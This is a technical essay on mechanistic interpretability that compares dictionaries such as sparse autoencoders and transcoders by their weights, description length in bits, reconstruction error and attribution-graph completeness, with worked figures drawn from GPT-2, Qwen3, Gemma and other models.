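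A dictionary uses only a few of its weights on each token. In the transcoder that Zhuo and colleagues trained for Qwen3-8B, 360 of the 1.18 million latents, or 0.03%, can be active on a token. If those 360 are spread evenly over the layers, their encoders and decoders contain about 29 million weights. Qwen3-8B uses almost all of its 8.2 billion weights on every token, apart from the tables that turn tokens into numbers. By this measure, the explanation of a single token is nearly 300 times smaller than the network.

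Finding those 360 latents takes more computation, because the encoder uses 4.8 billion weights to compare the activations with every latent in the dictionary. The decoder can then skip the inactive latents, and software such as CLT-Forge saves time by looking up only the active ones. Zhuo and colleagues used the same method to make each training step 2.9 times as fast. The 29 million weights are therefore enough for a reader who already knows which latents are active, but finding that out requires running the whole encoder.

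The advantage also shrinks as the text gets longer. With 360 active latents per token, the average latent is active once in about 3,300 tokens. An explanation of one short prompt may need only a small part of the dictionary, but an explanation that works for any text needs almost all of it. Stored weights are the right measure for a complete explanation of the network, and active weights are the right measure for an explanation of one prompt. Comparing a dictionary's active weights with a network's stored weights mixes the two measures.

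Some latents contribute nothing at either scale. Zhuo and colleagues counted a latent as dead if it had not been active during the last 8.2 million tokens of training. Their method left 3.2% of latents dead. A JumpReLU transcoder of the same size, trained with a penalty on the number of active latents, had 41.2% dead and reconstructed the MLP outputs less accurately. Both have 94 billion weights, but deleting the dead latents would leave about 91 billion in the first and 55 billion in the second, with practically no effect on their outputs for ordinary text.

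### Duplicates and compression

Other latents duplicate each other. When McDougall and colleagues joined single-layer dictionaries into multi-layer ones, they got latents at different layers for roughly the same concept. They solved this by choosing latents from the earliest layer upward and, after each choice, excluding the most similar latents in later layers. A cross-layer transcoder can represent such a concept once and write it to every layer that uses it. Ameisen and colleagues found that cross-layer transcoders needed far fewer latents in total than separate transcoders to reach the same performance. This reduction offset the extra weights per latent, and with equal training compute the cross-layer version performed as well or better, depending on the metric.

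Even without duplicates, the weights of a dictionary may be easier to compress than those of the network. GPT-2 small takes up 992 million bits at 8 bits per weight, so its dictionary would have to fit within that limit. The autoencoders, with 461 million weights, would fit at 2.2 bits per weight, but the cross-layer transcoder would need 0.6. For the Qwen transcoder, the figure is 0.7. Language models can stay useful at less than 2 bits per weight, so the autoencoders might conceivably fit. Getting a transcoder below 1 bit per weight would require deleting most of its weights or finding a rule that generates them.

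Ameisen and colleagues suggest one such rule. If a latent's decoder lists for different layers are related, one linear map for each pair of layers, shared by all latents, could turn a single list into the others, which would then not need to be stored. For the 512k transcoder on Gemma 3 1B, this would reduce 8.8 billion weights to about 1.6 billion, including 0.4 billion in the maps. They offer the idea as a possible optimisation and give no results for it.

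In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) trained transcoders of increasing width on one layer of Gemma 3 4B and checked how many latents had a close match in a second transcoder that differed only in its random seed. At a width of 32k, about 9,800 latents (30%) had a match. At a width of 1 million, 22,000 (2%) did. The network was the same in every case, so most latents in the widest transcoder depended on the training run as well as on the network. The unmatched latents still accounted for 86% of all activations.

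Most of the latents that recurred were near copies of single neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski call a latent a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder both have a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 with those of a single neuron. Across 13 open transcoders, these latents were a minority of the dictionary but produced around half of the activity in late layers. A receiver who has the network could reconstruct such a latent from the neuron's index and a list of corrections. At a similarity of 0.7, the corrections still contain half of the latent's squared length, so this method saves only about half a bit per weight.

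The other latents stayed closer to the random values they had at the start of training. In principle, the sender and receiver could both generate those values from a shared seed, so the sender would only need to transmit the changes. This would shorten the file without making it easier to understand, as would sending the recipe for training a network.

If many latents are approximately neurons, it makes sense to try using the neurons themselves. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons on each token and set the rest to zero, then trained one linear map per layer to correct the output. For Gemma 3 4B, each map has about 6.6 million weights, assuming a residual stream of 2,560 entries, whereas a transcoder with 262,144 latents has 1.3 billion. The model with pruned neurons matched the original's next-token predictions more closely than models with transcoders did, although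 it reconstructed the MLP outputs much less accurately. This is strong evidence that much of a transcoder's size is used to reproduce details that barely affect the predictions.

The neurons were worse than the latents at separating rare and specific concepts. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 two-word phrases, picking the latent and the neuron that best detected each one. The text that most strongly activated the latent contained the phrase in 75.6% of cases, compared with close to zero for the neuron. Some of the additional weights therefore represent concepts that no single neuron does, and a reader who needs those concepts can't get them from the smaller model.

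## When is a sparse code shorter than the activations it describes?

A sparse code is shorter than the activations it describes if few latents are active on each token and the text is long enough that the bits saved exceed the bits needed to send the decoder. The decoder takes far more bits than one token's activations, but the receiver needs it only once, while every token has new activations. Ayonrinde and colleagues estimate that one token's activations in GPT-2 small take 1,405 bits with a typical sparse autoencoder and 5,376 bits without one. At that rate, the bits saved exceed the size of the decoder after about 39,000 tokens. However, most or all of the saving may disappear if both versions are allowed the same amount of error.

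### Twenty-two bits for each active latent

To send a token's latents, the sender only has to list the active ones. Each item on the list consists of the latent's position in the dictionary and its strength. In a dictionary of D latents, the position takes log₂ D bits. If each strength takes B bits, the description length (DL) of an average token is at most

$$DL \lesssim L_0\,(B + \log_2 D)$$

Ayonrinde and colleagues apply this formula to an open-source autoencoder for layer 8 of GPT-2 small, which has 25,000 latents, about 65 of them active on each token. They assume 8-bit numbers and drop the sign bit because a latent's strength is never negative, so B is 7. A position takes log₂ 25,000 = 14.6 bits. Each active latent therefore takes 21.6 bits, and 65 of them take 1,405 bits. The positions account for about two thirds of this total.

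Sending all 768 entries of the residual stream directly, at 7 bits each, takes 5,376 bits. These entries can be negative, so each should also have a sign bit, which would raise the total to 6,144. At 21.6 bits per latent, the sparse code is shorter than 5,376 bits with up to 248 active latents.

Doubling the number of latents in the dictionary adds only one bit to each position, or 65 bits per token in this case. The wider dictionary still gives a shorter code if it needs no more than 62 active latents to reach the same error. Any reduction in active latents improves L0, however wide the dictionary has to be, but it shortens the code only if it saves more bits than the longer positions add.

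The formula gives an upper limit because a better code could use fewer bits. It wouldn't record the order of the latents, which the receiver doesn't need, and it would use fewer bits to identify common latents than rare ones. If all 25,000 latents were equally common and all 128 possible strengths equally likely, the entropy would be about 1,107 bits per token. Uneven frequencies would reduce it further.

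### The same error for both codes

The autoencoder explains only 93% of the variance in the activations, whereas the 5,376 bits reproduce them almost exactly, so Ayonrinde and colleagues call the comparison "slightly unfair". It is probably more unfair than that, because a receiver who tolerates an error of 7% can also accept much coarser rounding of the original 768 numbers.

In information theory, describing a quantity that follows a bell curve with an error of 7% of its variance takes at least ½ log₂(1/0.07), or 1.92 bits. If the 768 entries are independent and equally variable, the minimum for all of them is 1,473 bits. This is the worst case, because activations that are correlated or vary more in some directions than others need fewer bits.

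With ideal codes, the dense code takes at most 1,473 bits and the sparse code at most 1,107. Simple rounding would take somewhat more. Because both figures are upper bounds, the GPT-2 example doesn't show that the sparse code is shorter at equal accuracy. Finding out would require measuring the actual activations. The sparse code may still be much easier to read, since 65 latents that a person can look up one by one are more useful than 768 coarsely rounded numbers.

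### A latent for every activation

A one-hot code is the other extreme. It gives each possible activation vector its own latent, so L0 is 1. Ayonrinde and colleagues count one latent for every possible sequence of 128 tokens. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so specifying a position in this dictionary takes 128 × log₂ 50,257, or 1,999 bits. They give the total as 13,993 bits per token.

A reader who had calculated 1,999 asked them online where the larger number came from. They replied that they had multiplied 1,999 by 7, the number of bits in a strength, but that a one-hot latent arguably doesn't need a strength at all, and that 1,999 is still more than 1,405. Their formula adds the 7 bits instead of multiplying by them, which gives 2,006. With this correction, the typical autoencoder still has the shortest of the three codes, but the one-hot code is shorter than the dense one.

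If the sender only has to transmit the activations for a fixed body of text, and the decoder isn't counted, a code can use far fewer bits than the autoencoder's 2,006 per token. A billion tokens have at most a billion different activation vectors, so a dictionary with one latent for each vector needs only 30 bits per token to identify the right one. Counting the decoder as part of the message removes this advantage. Each latent has 768 weights, which take 6,144 bits at 8 bits per weight. If no activation vector repeats, the receiver uses each latent only once, so the one-hot code takes 6,174 bits per token, more than the plain activations.

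Ayonrinde and colleagues leave out the decoder because its size is fixed, while the number of bits needed for the latents grows with the amount of text. This is reasonable for a dictionary of fixed size. The decoder with 25,000 latents has 19.2 million weights, or 154 million bits at 8 bits per weight. The sparse code is 3,971 bits per token shorter than the 5,376-bit dense code, so it offsets the decoder after about 39,000 tokens. Over a billion tokens, the decoder adds only 0.15 bits per token. With the ideal codes, the sparse code would save only 366 bits per token even in the worst case for the dense code, and offsetting the decoder would take about 420,000 tokens. If the dictionary grows in step with the text, as the one-hot dictionary does, the decoder's bits per token never become negligible.

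### Choosing an autoencoder by its length

The procedure that Ayonrinde and colleagues use to choose an autoencoder has five steps.

1. Set the largest acceptable error.
2. Train autoencoders with different widths and levels of sparsity, all within this limit.
3. Round the strengths of the latents more and more coarsely until the error exceeds the limit, to find how much precision they need.
4. Count how often each latent takes each rounded value, including zero, calculate the entropy of each latent, and add up the results.
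5. Choose the autoencoder with the smallest total.

Step 4 replaces the rough formula with the actual frequencies. A latent that can only be on or off takes at most one bit per token, and much less if it is rarely on.

They tried the procedure on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. The autoencoders described the images themselves, not a neural network's activations. All the autoencoders had a mean squared error of about 0.0150 on new images. Rounding the strengths to roughly 5 bits changed this error by about 0.0001, no more than the differences between the autoencoders.

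The wide autoencoders with very few active latents had long codes because the positions of the active latents took so many bits. Their latents looked like whole digits copied from the dataset. The narrow autoencoders with many active latents also had long codes, because there were so many strengths to encode. Their latents looked like small fragments or blurred patterns covering the whole image. An autoencoder between these extremes had the shortest code. Its latents looked like pen strokes, which were the most useful building blocks because a stroke can be part of several different digits.

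This result is encouraging, but it comes from one small dataset at one level of error, and the judgement that strokes are the most meaningful parts was made by eye. Leaving the decoder out of the description length also matters more here than in a language model. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so a thousand latents take about 6.3 million bits at 8 bits per weight. Spread over 60,000 training images, that is 105 bits per image for every thousand latents. Counting the decoder would favour narrower dictionaries and might move the minimum. The procedure also takes a lot of compute, because researchers have to train many autoencoders to keep one. Ayonrinde and colleagues suggest that future work could add the entropy to the training objective.

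### When splitting a feature saves bits

A larger dictionary often replaces one latent with several narrower ones, which researchers call feature splitting. Some splits reveal a real distinction, but others waste space, as when a dictionary has dozens of latents for the letter P in different contexts. L0 can't distinguish the two, but Ayonrinde and colleagues argue that description length sometimes can.

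Their model has two features, A and B, each either present or absent. One dictionary has one latent for each feature, and both latents are active when both features are present. The split dictionary has three latents, for A alone, B alone, and both together, and at most one is active at a time. The two dictionaries reconstruct the activations equally well. Suppose A and B are each present on 10% of tokens. If they are independent, they occur together on 1% of tokens. The table compares this case with one in which they occur together on 8%.

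| | Together on 1% of tokens | Together on 8% of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| L0, two latents | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| L0, three latents | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| Bits per token, two latents | 0.938 | 0.938 |
| Bits per token, three latents | 0.954 | 0.685 |
| Bits per token, one joint code | 0.938 | 0.680 |

L0 falls in both cases, so a researcher who minimised L0 would always split. At these frequencies, description length favours splitting only if the features occur together on more than about 2.5% of tokens.

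The last row shows where the penalty for splitting comes from. Both dictionaries describe the same four situations: neither feature, A alone, B alone, or both. A joint code with one string for each situation would have the same length with either dictionary. The split dictionary takes more bits in the independent case only because the sender codes its three latents separately, which allows for combinations that never occur.

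The penalty is also tiny for rare features, and most latents are rare. If A and B are independent and each is present on 1% of tokens, splitting them adds only 0.00015 bits per token. The third latent also adds 768 weights to the decoder, or 6,144 bits at 8 bits each, which exceeds the total per-token penalty for the first 42 million tokens. A rule against pointless splitting of rare features therefore has to include the dictionary, which Ayonrinde and colleagues leave out.

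### Reading one latent at a time

Adding up separate codes makes sense if people are going to read the latents separately, as independent additivity requires. With 25,000 latents there are 312 million possible pairs, far too many to learn as special cases. In symbols, if e(z) is the explanation of a set of active latents, it should be approximately the sum of the explanations of the individual latents:

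$$e\Big(\sum_i z_i\Big) \approx \sum_i e(z_i)$$

Independent additivity means that each latent can be explained separately and the explanations combined, just as a reader who knows "big", "blue" and "ball" can understand "big blue ball". An autoencoder's reconstruction meets this condition automatically, because the decoder adds up one vector for each active latent. However, the latents' effects on the rest of the network may not add up, because later layers are nonlinear. A nonlinear decoder might give a shorter code, but independent additivity rules it out because the meaning of each latent could then depend on all the others.

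The requirement still allows some structure. Ayonrinde and colleagues propose arranging latents in trees, in which a latent can be active only if its parent is. Every bird is an animal, so the sender can first transmit whether "animal" is active, and transmit "bird" only if it is. Writing H(p) for the entropy of a yes-or-no variable with probability p, the tree takes

$$H(p_{\text{animal}}) + p_{\text{animal}}\,H(p_{\text{bird}\mid\text{animal}})$$

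bits. An ordinary sparse autoencoder would tend to learn "bird" and "animal other than a bird" as separate latents that are never active together. If 20% of tokens concern animals and half of those concern birds, the separate latents take 0.938 bits per token and the tree takes 0.922. L0 is higher for the tree, at 0.3 instead of 0.2, because a bird activates two latents. (The paper's formula for this L0 adds the conditional probability of "bird", apparently by mistake for the plain probability.) The tree always gives the shorter code, but like the penalty for splitting, the saving shrinks quickly for rarer concepts. At 10% animals and 4% birds it is less than 1%. A stronger reason to use trees may be that they match the way people organise concepts.

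Another weakness of sparsity is that several explanations of the same activation can be equally sparse. Suppose a dictionary contains the directions f₁, f₂ and f₃, where f₃ = f₂ − 3f₁. The activation vector f₁ + f₂ can then also be written as 4f₁ + f₃. Both descriptions are exact and use two latents. If f₂ and f₃ have different labels, the two descriptions give the reader different explanations.

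Description length can break the tie. If f₁ has strength 1 on half the tokens where it is active and strength 4 on one in 64 of them, encoding strength 1 takes 1 bit and encoding strength 4 takes 6. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), which assesses interpretability methods by general standards for good explanations, lists uniqueness among three problems solved by replacing sparsity with description length, and cites Ayonrinde for it. The other two are unwanted feature splitting and the choice of dictionary width.

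Description length does not fully solve the problem of uniqueness, because the frequencies that set the code lengths depend on which descriptions the encoder has chosen in the past. If the encoder regularly chose f₁ at strength 4, that strength would be common and its code would be short. Description length therefore gives a unique answer only after the code is fixed, and even then two descriptions can have the same length. *Evaluating Explanations* also leaves open whether the latents are relevant to the network's behaviour, and whether they are hard to vary, meaning that changing the details of the explanation would make it work less well.

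### Blocks instead of single directions

A dictionary of single directions tends to cover a continuous concept, such as the orientation of a curve, with many latents, each for a narrow range of angles. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) instead groups the directions into blocks. When a block of b directions is active, the sender transmits the block's position once, then b numbers that locate the activation within the block. Ayonrinde and colleagues had mentioned that such groups are compatible with independent additivity, since a person can still study one block at a time.

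Fel and colleagues also charged for more of the message. With k active blocks out of G, their description length for one activation vector x is

$$L_\delta(x) = \log_2\binom{G}{k} + L_\delta(z) + L_\delta(r) + \frac{1}{N}L(D)$$

The first term encodes which blocks are active, but not their order. The other terms cover the numbers within those blocks, the remaining error r, and the dictionary D, whose bits are divided among the N vectors it describes. The tolerance δ determines how precisely the sender must transmit the numbers and the error.

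They tested this on DINOv3, a vision model, using the 768 numbers that its final layer produces for each patch of an image. To choose the tolerance, they rounded these numbers more and more coarsely and checked how well simple classifiers could still use them. Recognising and outlining objects hardly got worse until the error reached about 20% of the variance, but estimating depth allowed only about 10%. Choosing the tolerance this way is more defensible than picking a number, although it gives a different answer for each use.

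Fel and colleagues then trained 288 dictionaries of three designs. In the design that keeps the directions within a block at right angles, with an error of 20%, blocks gave shorter descriptions than single directions at every width and sparsity. The best block size was two to four. In a design with fewer constraints, the best size ranged from one to three, so a single direction was sometimes as good as any block. Description length changed little near the best size, so the researchers were confident in the general advantage of blocks but not in a particular size.

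The blocks also undid some feature splitting. In InceptionV1, an older image-recognition network, earlier researchers had found neurons and sparse latents that each respond to curves within a narrow range of angles. A single block covered every angle. The many narrow latents evidently came from describing a continuous quantity with separate directions, and counting the bits for both strengths and positions can reveal this. It is unclear whether blocks save as many bits in language models, because pictures may have more continuous concepts than text does.

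### Short codes with mixed latents

A short code can still have latents that are hard to interpret. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello, 2026) again treats the latents as the message and the error as what the receiver loses, but it measures length by L0 and does not count the length of the dictionary. It adds a third quantity, polysemanticity, which is the degree to which latents mix several concepts. Requiring latents to mix fewer concepts rules out some dictionaries, so the best code either stays the same or becomes longer or less accurate.

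A toy model has three concepts, A, B and C, but only two latents, both of which may be active at once. One option is to represent B and C and ignore A. Another is to replace the latent for B with one for A and B together, which is active whenever A is present. The mixed latent gives a lower error if B occurs with A more often than without it. If A and B are each present on 10% of tokens, mixing them lowers the error if they occur together on 8% of tokens, but not if they are independent.

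How often concepts occur together matters here, not whether they are correlated. If concepts A and B are each present on 90% of tokens, independently of each other, their correlation is zero, but B still occurs with A nine times as often as without it. Similarly, in the splitting model of Ayonrinde and colleagues, a latent for the combination shortens the description when A and B often occur together. This is the right result if the combination is a real concept, like a two-word name. If it is two unrelated concepts that happen to share a context, the shorter code is harder to understand, and the number of bits doesn't distinguish the two cases.

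The toy model assumes that concepts are either on or off and point at right angles to one another, which is unlikely to be exactly true of a language model. Mencattini and colleagues therefore looked for the same trade-off in autoencoders trained on Google's Gemma. Nobody knows Gemma's true concepts, so they checked nine existing measures of autoencoder quality. They reasoned that a good measure of mixing should improve as the autoencoder is allowed more active latents and more error. For one family of autoencoders, a measure based on a language model's judgements moved the wrong way in 89% of comparisons and the best of the nine did so in 35%, where chance would give 50%.

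Mencattini and colleagues conclude that the existing measures are unreliable, but their evidence is weaker than it looks. Their theorem is about the best autoencoder possible within given limits, while the experiment compared individual autoencoders that may be far from the best, so even an accurate measure could fail the test. The experiment also provides little evidence about description length itself. For dictionaries of equal width, the bit formula and L0 give the same ranking as long as the strengths need equal precision. When widths differ, L0 ignores the wider dictionary's extra weights and the extra bits needed to specify positions in it.

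## How should unexplained error and borrowed parts be charged?

The sparse code for GPT-2 small takes only 1,405 bits per token partly because it leaves out 7% of the variance in the activations. Researchers can account for that 7% in three ways. They can set a tolerance and ignore any error below it. They can require the sender to transmit the residual, which is the original activations minus the reconstruction. Or they can put the reconstruction back into the network and measure how much worse its predictions become, in bits or in lost training compute. The 7% adds no bits under a tolerance of 10%, adds about 3,900 bits per token if the residual is transmitted, and may add only a fraction of a bit if only next-token prediction matters.

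Ayonrinde and colleagues use a tolerance, which ignores error up to a limit and rules out any dictionary that exceeds it. This makes sense if the purpose of the explanation determines the limit, as when Fel and colleagues chose theirs by testing how well classifiers still worked. Otherwise the limit is arbitrary, and small differences around it matter too much. If the limit is 7%, an error of 6.9% adds no penalty, while an error of 7.1% rules the dictionary out.

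### Sending the residual

Suppose the receiver must recover the activations to the same precision as in the plain list, which takes 5,376 bits. The residual has 7% of the original variance, so its entries are typically about a quarter as large (the square root of 0.07 is 0.26) and need about two bits fewer each with the same rounding step. More precisely, the saving per entry is ½ log₂ of the ratio between the two variances, again 1.92 bits, or 1,473 bits over 768 entries. The residual therefore takes 3,903 bits, and the latents add 1,405, which brings the total to about 5,308. That is only 68 bits, or 1.3%, shorter than the plain list, because the latents take up nearly as many bits as they save. At 68 bits per token, offsetting the decoder's 154 million bits takes about 2.3 million tokens, compared with 39,000 when the error was not counted. Finer rounding adds the same number of bits to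 both methods, so the saving stays at 68 bits and becomes a smaller share of the total.

This calculation assumes that the 768 entries are independent, follow bell curves and have equal variance, both in the activations and in the residual. Real activations vary more in some directions than in others. A principal-components code rotates the list so that its entries are uncorrelated, then uses more bits for the entries with more variance. The receiver also needs the rotation, which takes 4.7 million bits at 8 bits per number, far fewer than the decoder.

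Suppose that 100 of the 768 directions contain 90% of the variance. The principal-components code then takes 4,473 bits at the same precision, 903 fewer than the plain list. Whether the sparse code is shorter still depends on how the autoencoder's error is spread across the directions. If the autoencoder leaves 7% of the variance in every direction, the residual also takes 903 fewer bits, and the sparse code with its residual is 68 bits shorter than the principal-components code. If the error is the same size in every direction, the residual takes 3,903 bits as before, and the total is 835 bits longer. The second case is probably closer to the truth, because training on squared error favors reproducing the directions with the most variance, which leaves a flatter residual. If the receiver accepts an error of 7%, the principal-components code would take 570 bits in this example, about half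 as many as even the ideal sparse code.

Cross-layer transcoders do better by the same calculation. The largest one that Ameisen and colleagues trained for their 18-layer model has an average reconstruction error of about 11.5% with 88 active latents per token. If the error is a share of the variance, the transcoder saves 1.56 bits on each number in the MLP outputs. Assuming a residual stream of 1,000 entries, that is about 26,500 bits per token over 17 layers, while encoding 88 latents out of 10 million takes about 2,700 bits. The saving is large because one latent can describe part of the output of many layers. The decoder would take 720 billion bits, so offsetting it would require about 30 million tokens, which is not much text for a language model. However, a dense code could also exploit the similarities between layers, so comparing the transcoder with a plain list overstates its advantage.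 The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has an error of 21.7% and would save only 1.1 bits per number.

### Three dictionaries and three winners

The table compares three invented dictionaries with 25,000 latents each, under the same assumptions as the GPT-2 calculation. All lengths are in bits per token.

| Active latents | Variance explained | Latents | Residual | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 88% | 692 | 4,201 | 4,893 |
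| 65 | 93% | 1,405 | 3,903 | 5,308 |
| 130 | 96% | 2,809 | 3,593 | 6,402 |

With a tolerance of 10%, the dictionary with 65 active latents is best because it has the shortest code within the limit. If the sender has to transmit the residual, the dictionary with 32 is best. If the researcher looks only at the network's predictions, the dictionary with 130 will probably be best because it has the smallest error.

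Converting the damage to predictions into bits and adding it to the length of the code doesn't work, because the damage is too small by comparison. A network that guesses uniformly among GPT-2's 50,257 tokens needs 15.6 bits to encode the next one, so even destroying its abilities completely adds fewer than 16 bits per token. Describing the activations takes hundreds or thousands of bits. By this measure, the best explanation would be to send no latents at all, since a receiver who only wants the next token doesn't need the activations.

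The ranking of real methods also depends on the convention. In Shabalin and Piotrowski's comparison, pruned neurons matched the network's predictions better than transcoders did but reconstructed the MLP outputs much less accurately, so charging for the residual would reverse the ranking. Gao and colleagues compared autoencoders for GPT-2 small at 128 active latents per token and found that, at the same squared error, TopK autoencoders damaged the predictions less than autoencoders with other activation functions did.

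Errors of the same size can destroy different information. Deshpande (2026), in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, proves this with a two-dimensional example. Two reconstructions have the same squared error and sparsity, but one distorts the first coordinate and the other distorts the second. Someone who wants to read off the first coordinate should prefer the reconstruction that distorts the second. Deshpande then trained three pairs of autoencoders on GPT-2 small. The training objective for one autoencoder in each pair included a penalty for changes in what a linear formula, refitted to the reconstruction, could predict. On new text, the penalty reduced those changes by 10.6 to 11.4% with practically the same squared error.

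The modified autoencoders preserved the network's predictions on ordinary text about as well as the standard ones. They did worse on a standard test of whether the network can identify which person in a sentence is the indirect object. A residual charge based on squared error would reflect neither the gain nor the loss.

The percentage of variance explained can also be misleading when researchers compare networks. It may rise just because the activations have grown.

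According to the research log *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026), explained variance in the middle layers can look better in larger models at a fixed sparsity while the reconstructions preserve behaviour less well. To illustrate with invented numbers, an error of 4 leaves 10% of a variance of 40 unexplained, while a larger error of 6 leaves only 6% of a variance of 100 unexplained. The log records one individual's experiments, with no claim of a scaling law, but the arithmetic applies to any comparison between networks whose activations differ in variance.

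### Damage measured in training compute

Researchers often compare the damage to predictions with the damage from setting the activations to zero. By this measure, the autoencoder that Gao and colleagues trained on one layer of GPT-4, with 16 million latents, recovered 98.2% of the loss. But setting the activations to zero does so much damage that almost any reconstruction gets a high score. Gao and colleagues therefore also used a measure now called pretraining compute recovered, which is the compute needed to train a language model to the same loss as GPT-4 with the autoencoder inserted, as a share of GPT-4's own pretraining compute. The result was 10%.

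That result dates from 2024, and few researchers have reported the measure since. Bushnaq and colleagues used it in 2026 for their parameter decomposition of a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They found the point in the model's original training run at which its loss matched that of the decomposed model. The table gives their results for several ways of running the decomposition. A helper network estimates how necessary each subcomponent (a rank-one piece of a weight matrix) is on each token. The results leave out the weights that the subcomponents don't capture.

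| Subcomponents in use | Loss | Extra bits per token | Loss recovered from uniform guessing | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| All | 2.72 | 0.01 | 99.9% | 82.4% |
| Unnecessary ones weakened at random | 2.84 | 0.19 | 98.4% | 26.9% |
| Only those with estimated importance above 0 | 2.94 | 0.33 | 97.2% | 11.8% |
| Only those with estimated importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 0.45 | 96.2% | 8.0% |

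The two middle columns are calculations that assume the loss is in natural-log units and the worst case is uniform guessing among the model's 50,277 tokens. Loss recovered never falls below 96%, while compute recovered falls from 82.4% to 8.0%. Late in training, it takes a lot of compute to reduce the loss slightly, so a rise of 0.01 in the loss is equivalent to losing almost a fifth of the compute.

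The 82.4% figure comes from using every subcomponent on every token, so it doesn't describe a sparse explanation. With only the subcomponents that the helper network marks as necessary, the decomposition recovers 8 to 12%, about the same as Gao and colleagues' autoencoder. The decomposition covers all of a model's attention and MLP weight matrices, about 28 million of its 67 million parameters, whereas the autoencoder replaced one layer. But the model is far smaller than GPT-4. Bushnaq and colleagues also warn that the comparison assumes the two models were trained with about equal compute efficiency.

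Pretraining compute recovered is a good way to state accuracy, since readers can tell that 10% is a serious loss but might not recognize that about 0.3 bits is. But it isn't a description length, so it can't be added to one. It also doesn't identify which abilities the explanation misses, because a network with a damaged layer can have the same average loss as a partly trained network and make quite different mistakes.

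### How an attribution graph becomes exact

Ameisen and colleagues avoid the loss of accuracy in their attribution graphs by copying the error from the network for each prompt.

1. They run the original network and save its MLP outputs y, its attention patterns, and the numbers by which its normalisation steps divide the activations.
2. They run the cross-layer transcoder on the saved activations to get its approximation ŷ of each MLP output.
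3. For every layer and token, they calculate the error e = y − ŷ and add it back as a constant, which appears in the graph as an error node.
4. They keep the attention patterns and the normalisation numbers fixed at their saved values.

Since ŷ + e equals y by definition, the result matches the network no matter how bad the transcoder is. A transcoder with no latents would still produce an exact graph of error nodes, input tokens and outputs. An error node influences later nodes, but nothing in the graph influences it, so the graph can't explain where the error came from. The open-source tool *circuit-tracer* also includes error nodes as sources, alongside latents and input tokens.

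Attention and normalisation are both nonlinear. An attention layer compares tokens to decide how much information to move between them, and a normalisation step divides a list of numbers by a measure of its size. When both are held fixed, each latent's input is a sum of contributions from earlier nodes, and each contribution equals the earlier node's strength times a constant. Researchers can then calculate exactly how much each node contributed.

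We can count what such a graph would borrow from GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. The errors come to 12 × 768 = 9,216 numbers per token. For each token, every attention head has one number for that token and one for each earlier token, so n tokens have 72n(n + 1) attention numbers. At 127 tokens, the graph borrows as many attention numbers as error numbers. At 1,000 tokens, it borrows 72 million attention numbers and 9.2 million error numbers. Many attention numbers are close to zero and would compress well, but their count still grows with the square of the number of tokens. The 25 normalisation numbers per token are negligible.

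The borrowed parts sometimes contain the whole explanation. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later says "Aunt", the network predicts "Sally". The graph shows that the earlier "Sally" caused the prediction, but not that the network attended to it because "Aunt" came before it. Ameisen and colleagues say that fixed attention makes their graphs essentially useless in many cases. Error nodes can hide as much. When a request for malware was written in scrambled capital letters, almost all the nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes, so no one could trace what led to the refusal.

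To measure how much of a graph comes from errors, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute strength of each connection and scale the inputs of every node so that they add up to 1. If A is the table of scaled connections, the influence of one node on another over paths of any length is the corresponding entry of

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that can be traced all the way back to the input tokens. The completeness score gives partial credit by measuring how much of the direct input to the important nodes comes from latents or tokens rather than errors.

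On one example prompt, the cross-layer transcoder had a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61, while a set of separate transcoders, one per layer, had 0.78 and 0.37. The replacement scores differ much more because errors accumulate along a path. If every node got 20% of its input from errors, a two-step path would keep 0.8², or 64%, of the influence, and a four-step path would keep 41%. Under this simple model, the scores imply paths of 2.2 steps for the cross-layer transcoder and 4.0 for the separate ones. Ameisen and colleagues measured average path lengths of 2.3 and 3.7 on a different prompt. So the cross-layer transcoder's advantage seems to come mainly from shorter paths, not smaller errors. This is only an advantage if the shorter paths are real, and in one case they may not be. Ameisen and colleagues report that separate transcoders showed latents for Copenhagen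 and Denmark reinforcing one another over several layers, while the cross-layer graph collapsed the sequence.

Removing minor nodes from a graph shortens it but increases the unexplained part, because the scores count the removed nodes as error. For a prompt about an acronym, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness score of 0.87, one with 55 nodes had 0.70, and one with 27 had 0.58. Going from 27 nodes to 55 adds 0.12 to the score, while going from 137 to 236 adds only 0.04. Sparse codes have the same tradeoff between length and error, although a number of nodes is not a length in bits.

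Neither score penalizes a graph for using fixed attention patterns, so a graph could score 1 on both and leave out the interesting part. The copied numbers are also correct for only one run. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes inside the network and inside the local replacement model, the effects one layer later were reasonably similar (cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew considerably over further layers. An explanation covering changed inputs would need new error terms for each one.

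### Is the error random?

If an autoencoder's errors have a pattern, the sender might be able to describe them in fewer bits. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found such patterns across about 247,000 activations from Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. They fitted linear formulas to predict an autoencoder's error from the original activation. Depending on the autoencoder, the formulas explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the errors, and between 70% and 95% of the variance in their squared size. Larger autoencoders also tended to have trouble with the same tokens as smaller ones.

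An error that can be predicted from the original activation can still take many bits to send, because the receiver doesn't have that activation. If an activation has two independent entries and the autoencoder reproduces only the first, the error equals the second. Anyone who has the activation can predict this error perfectly, but the receiver has only the first entry, so the second must be sent in full. In general, if the decoder is the best linear decoder for its latents, the error is uncorrelated with all of them, so no further linear formula can recover any of it from the latents alone.

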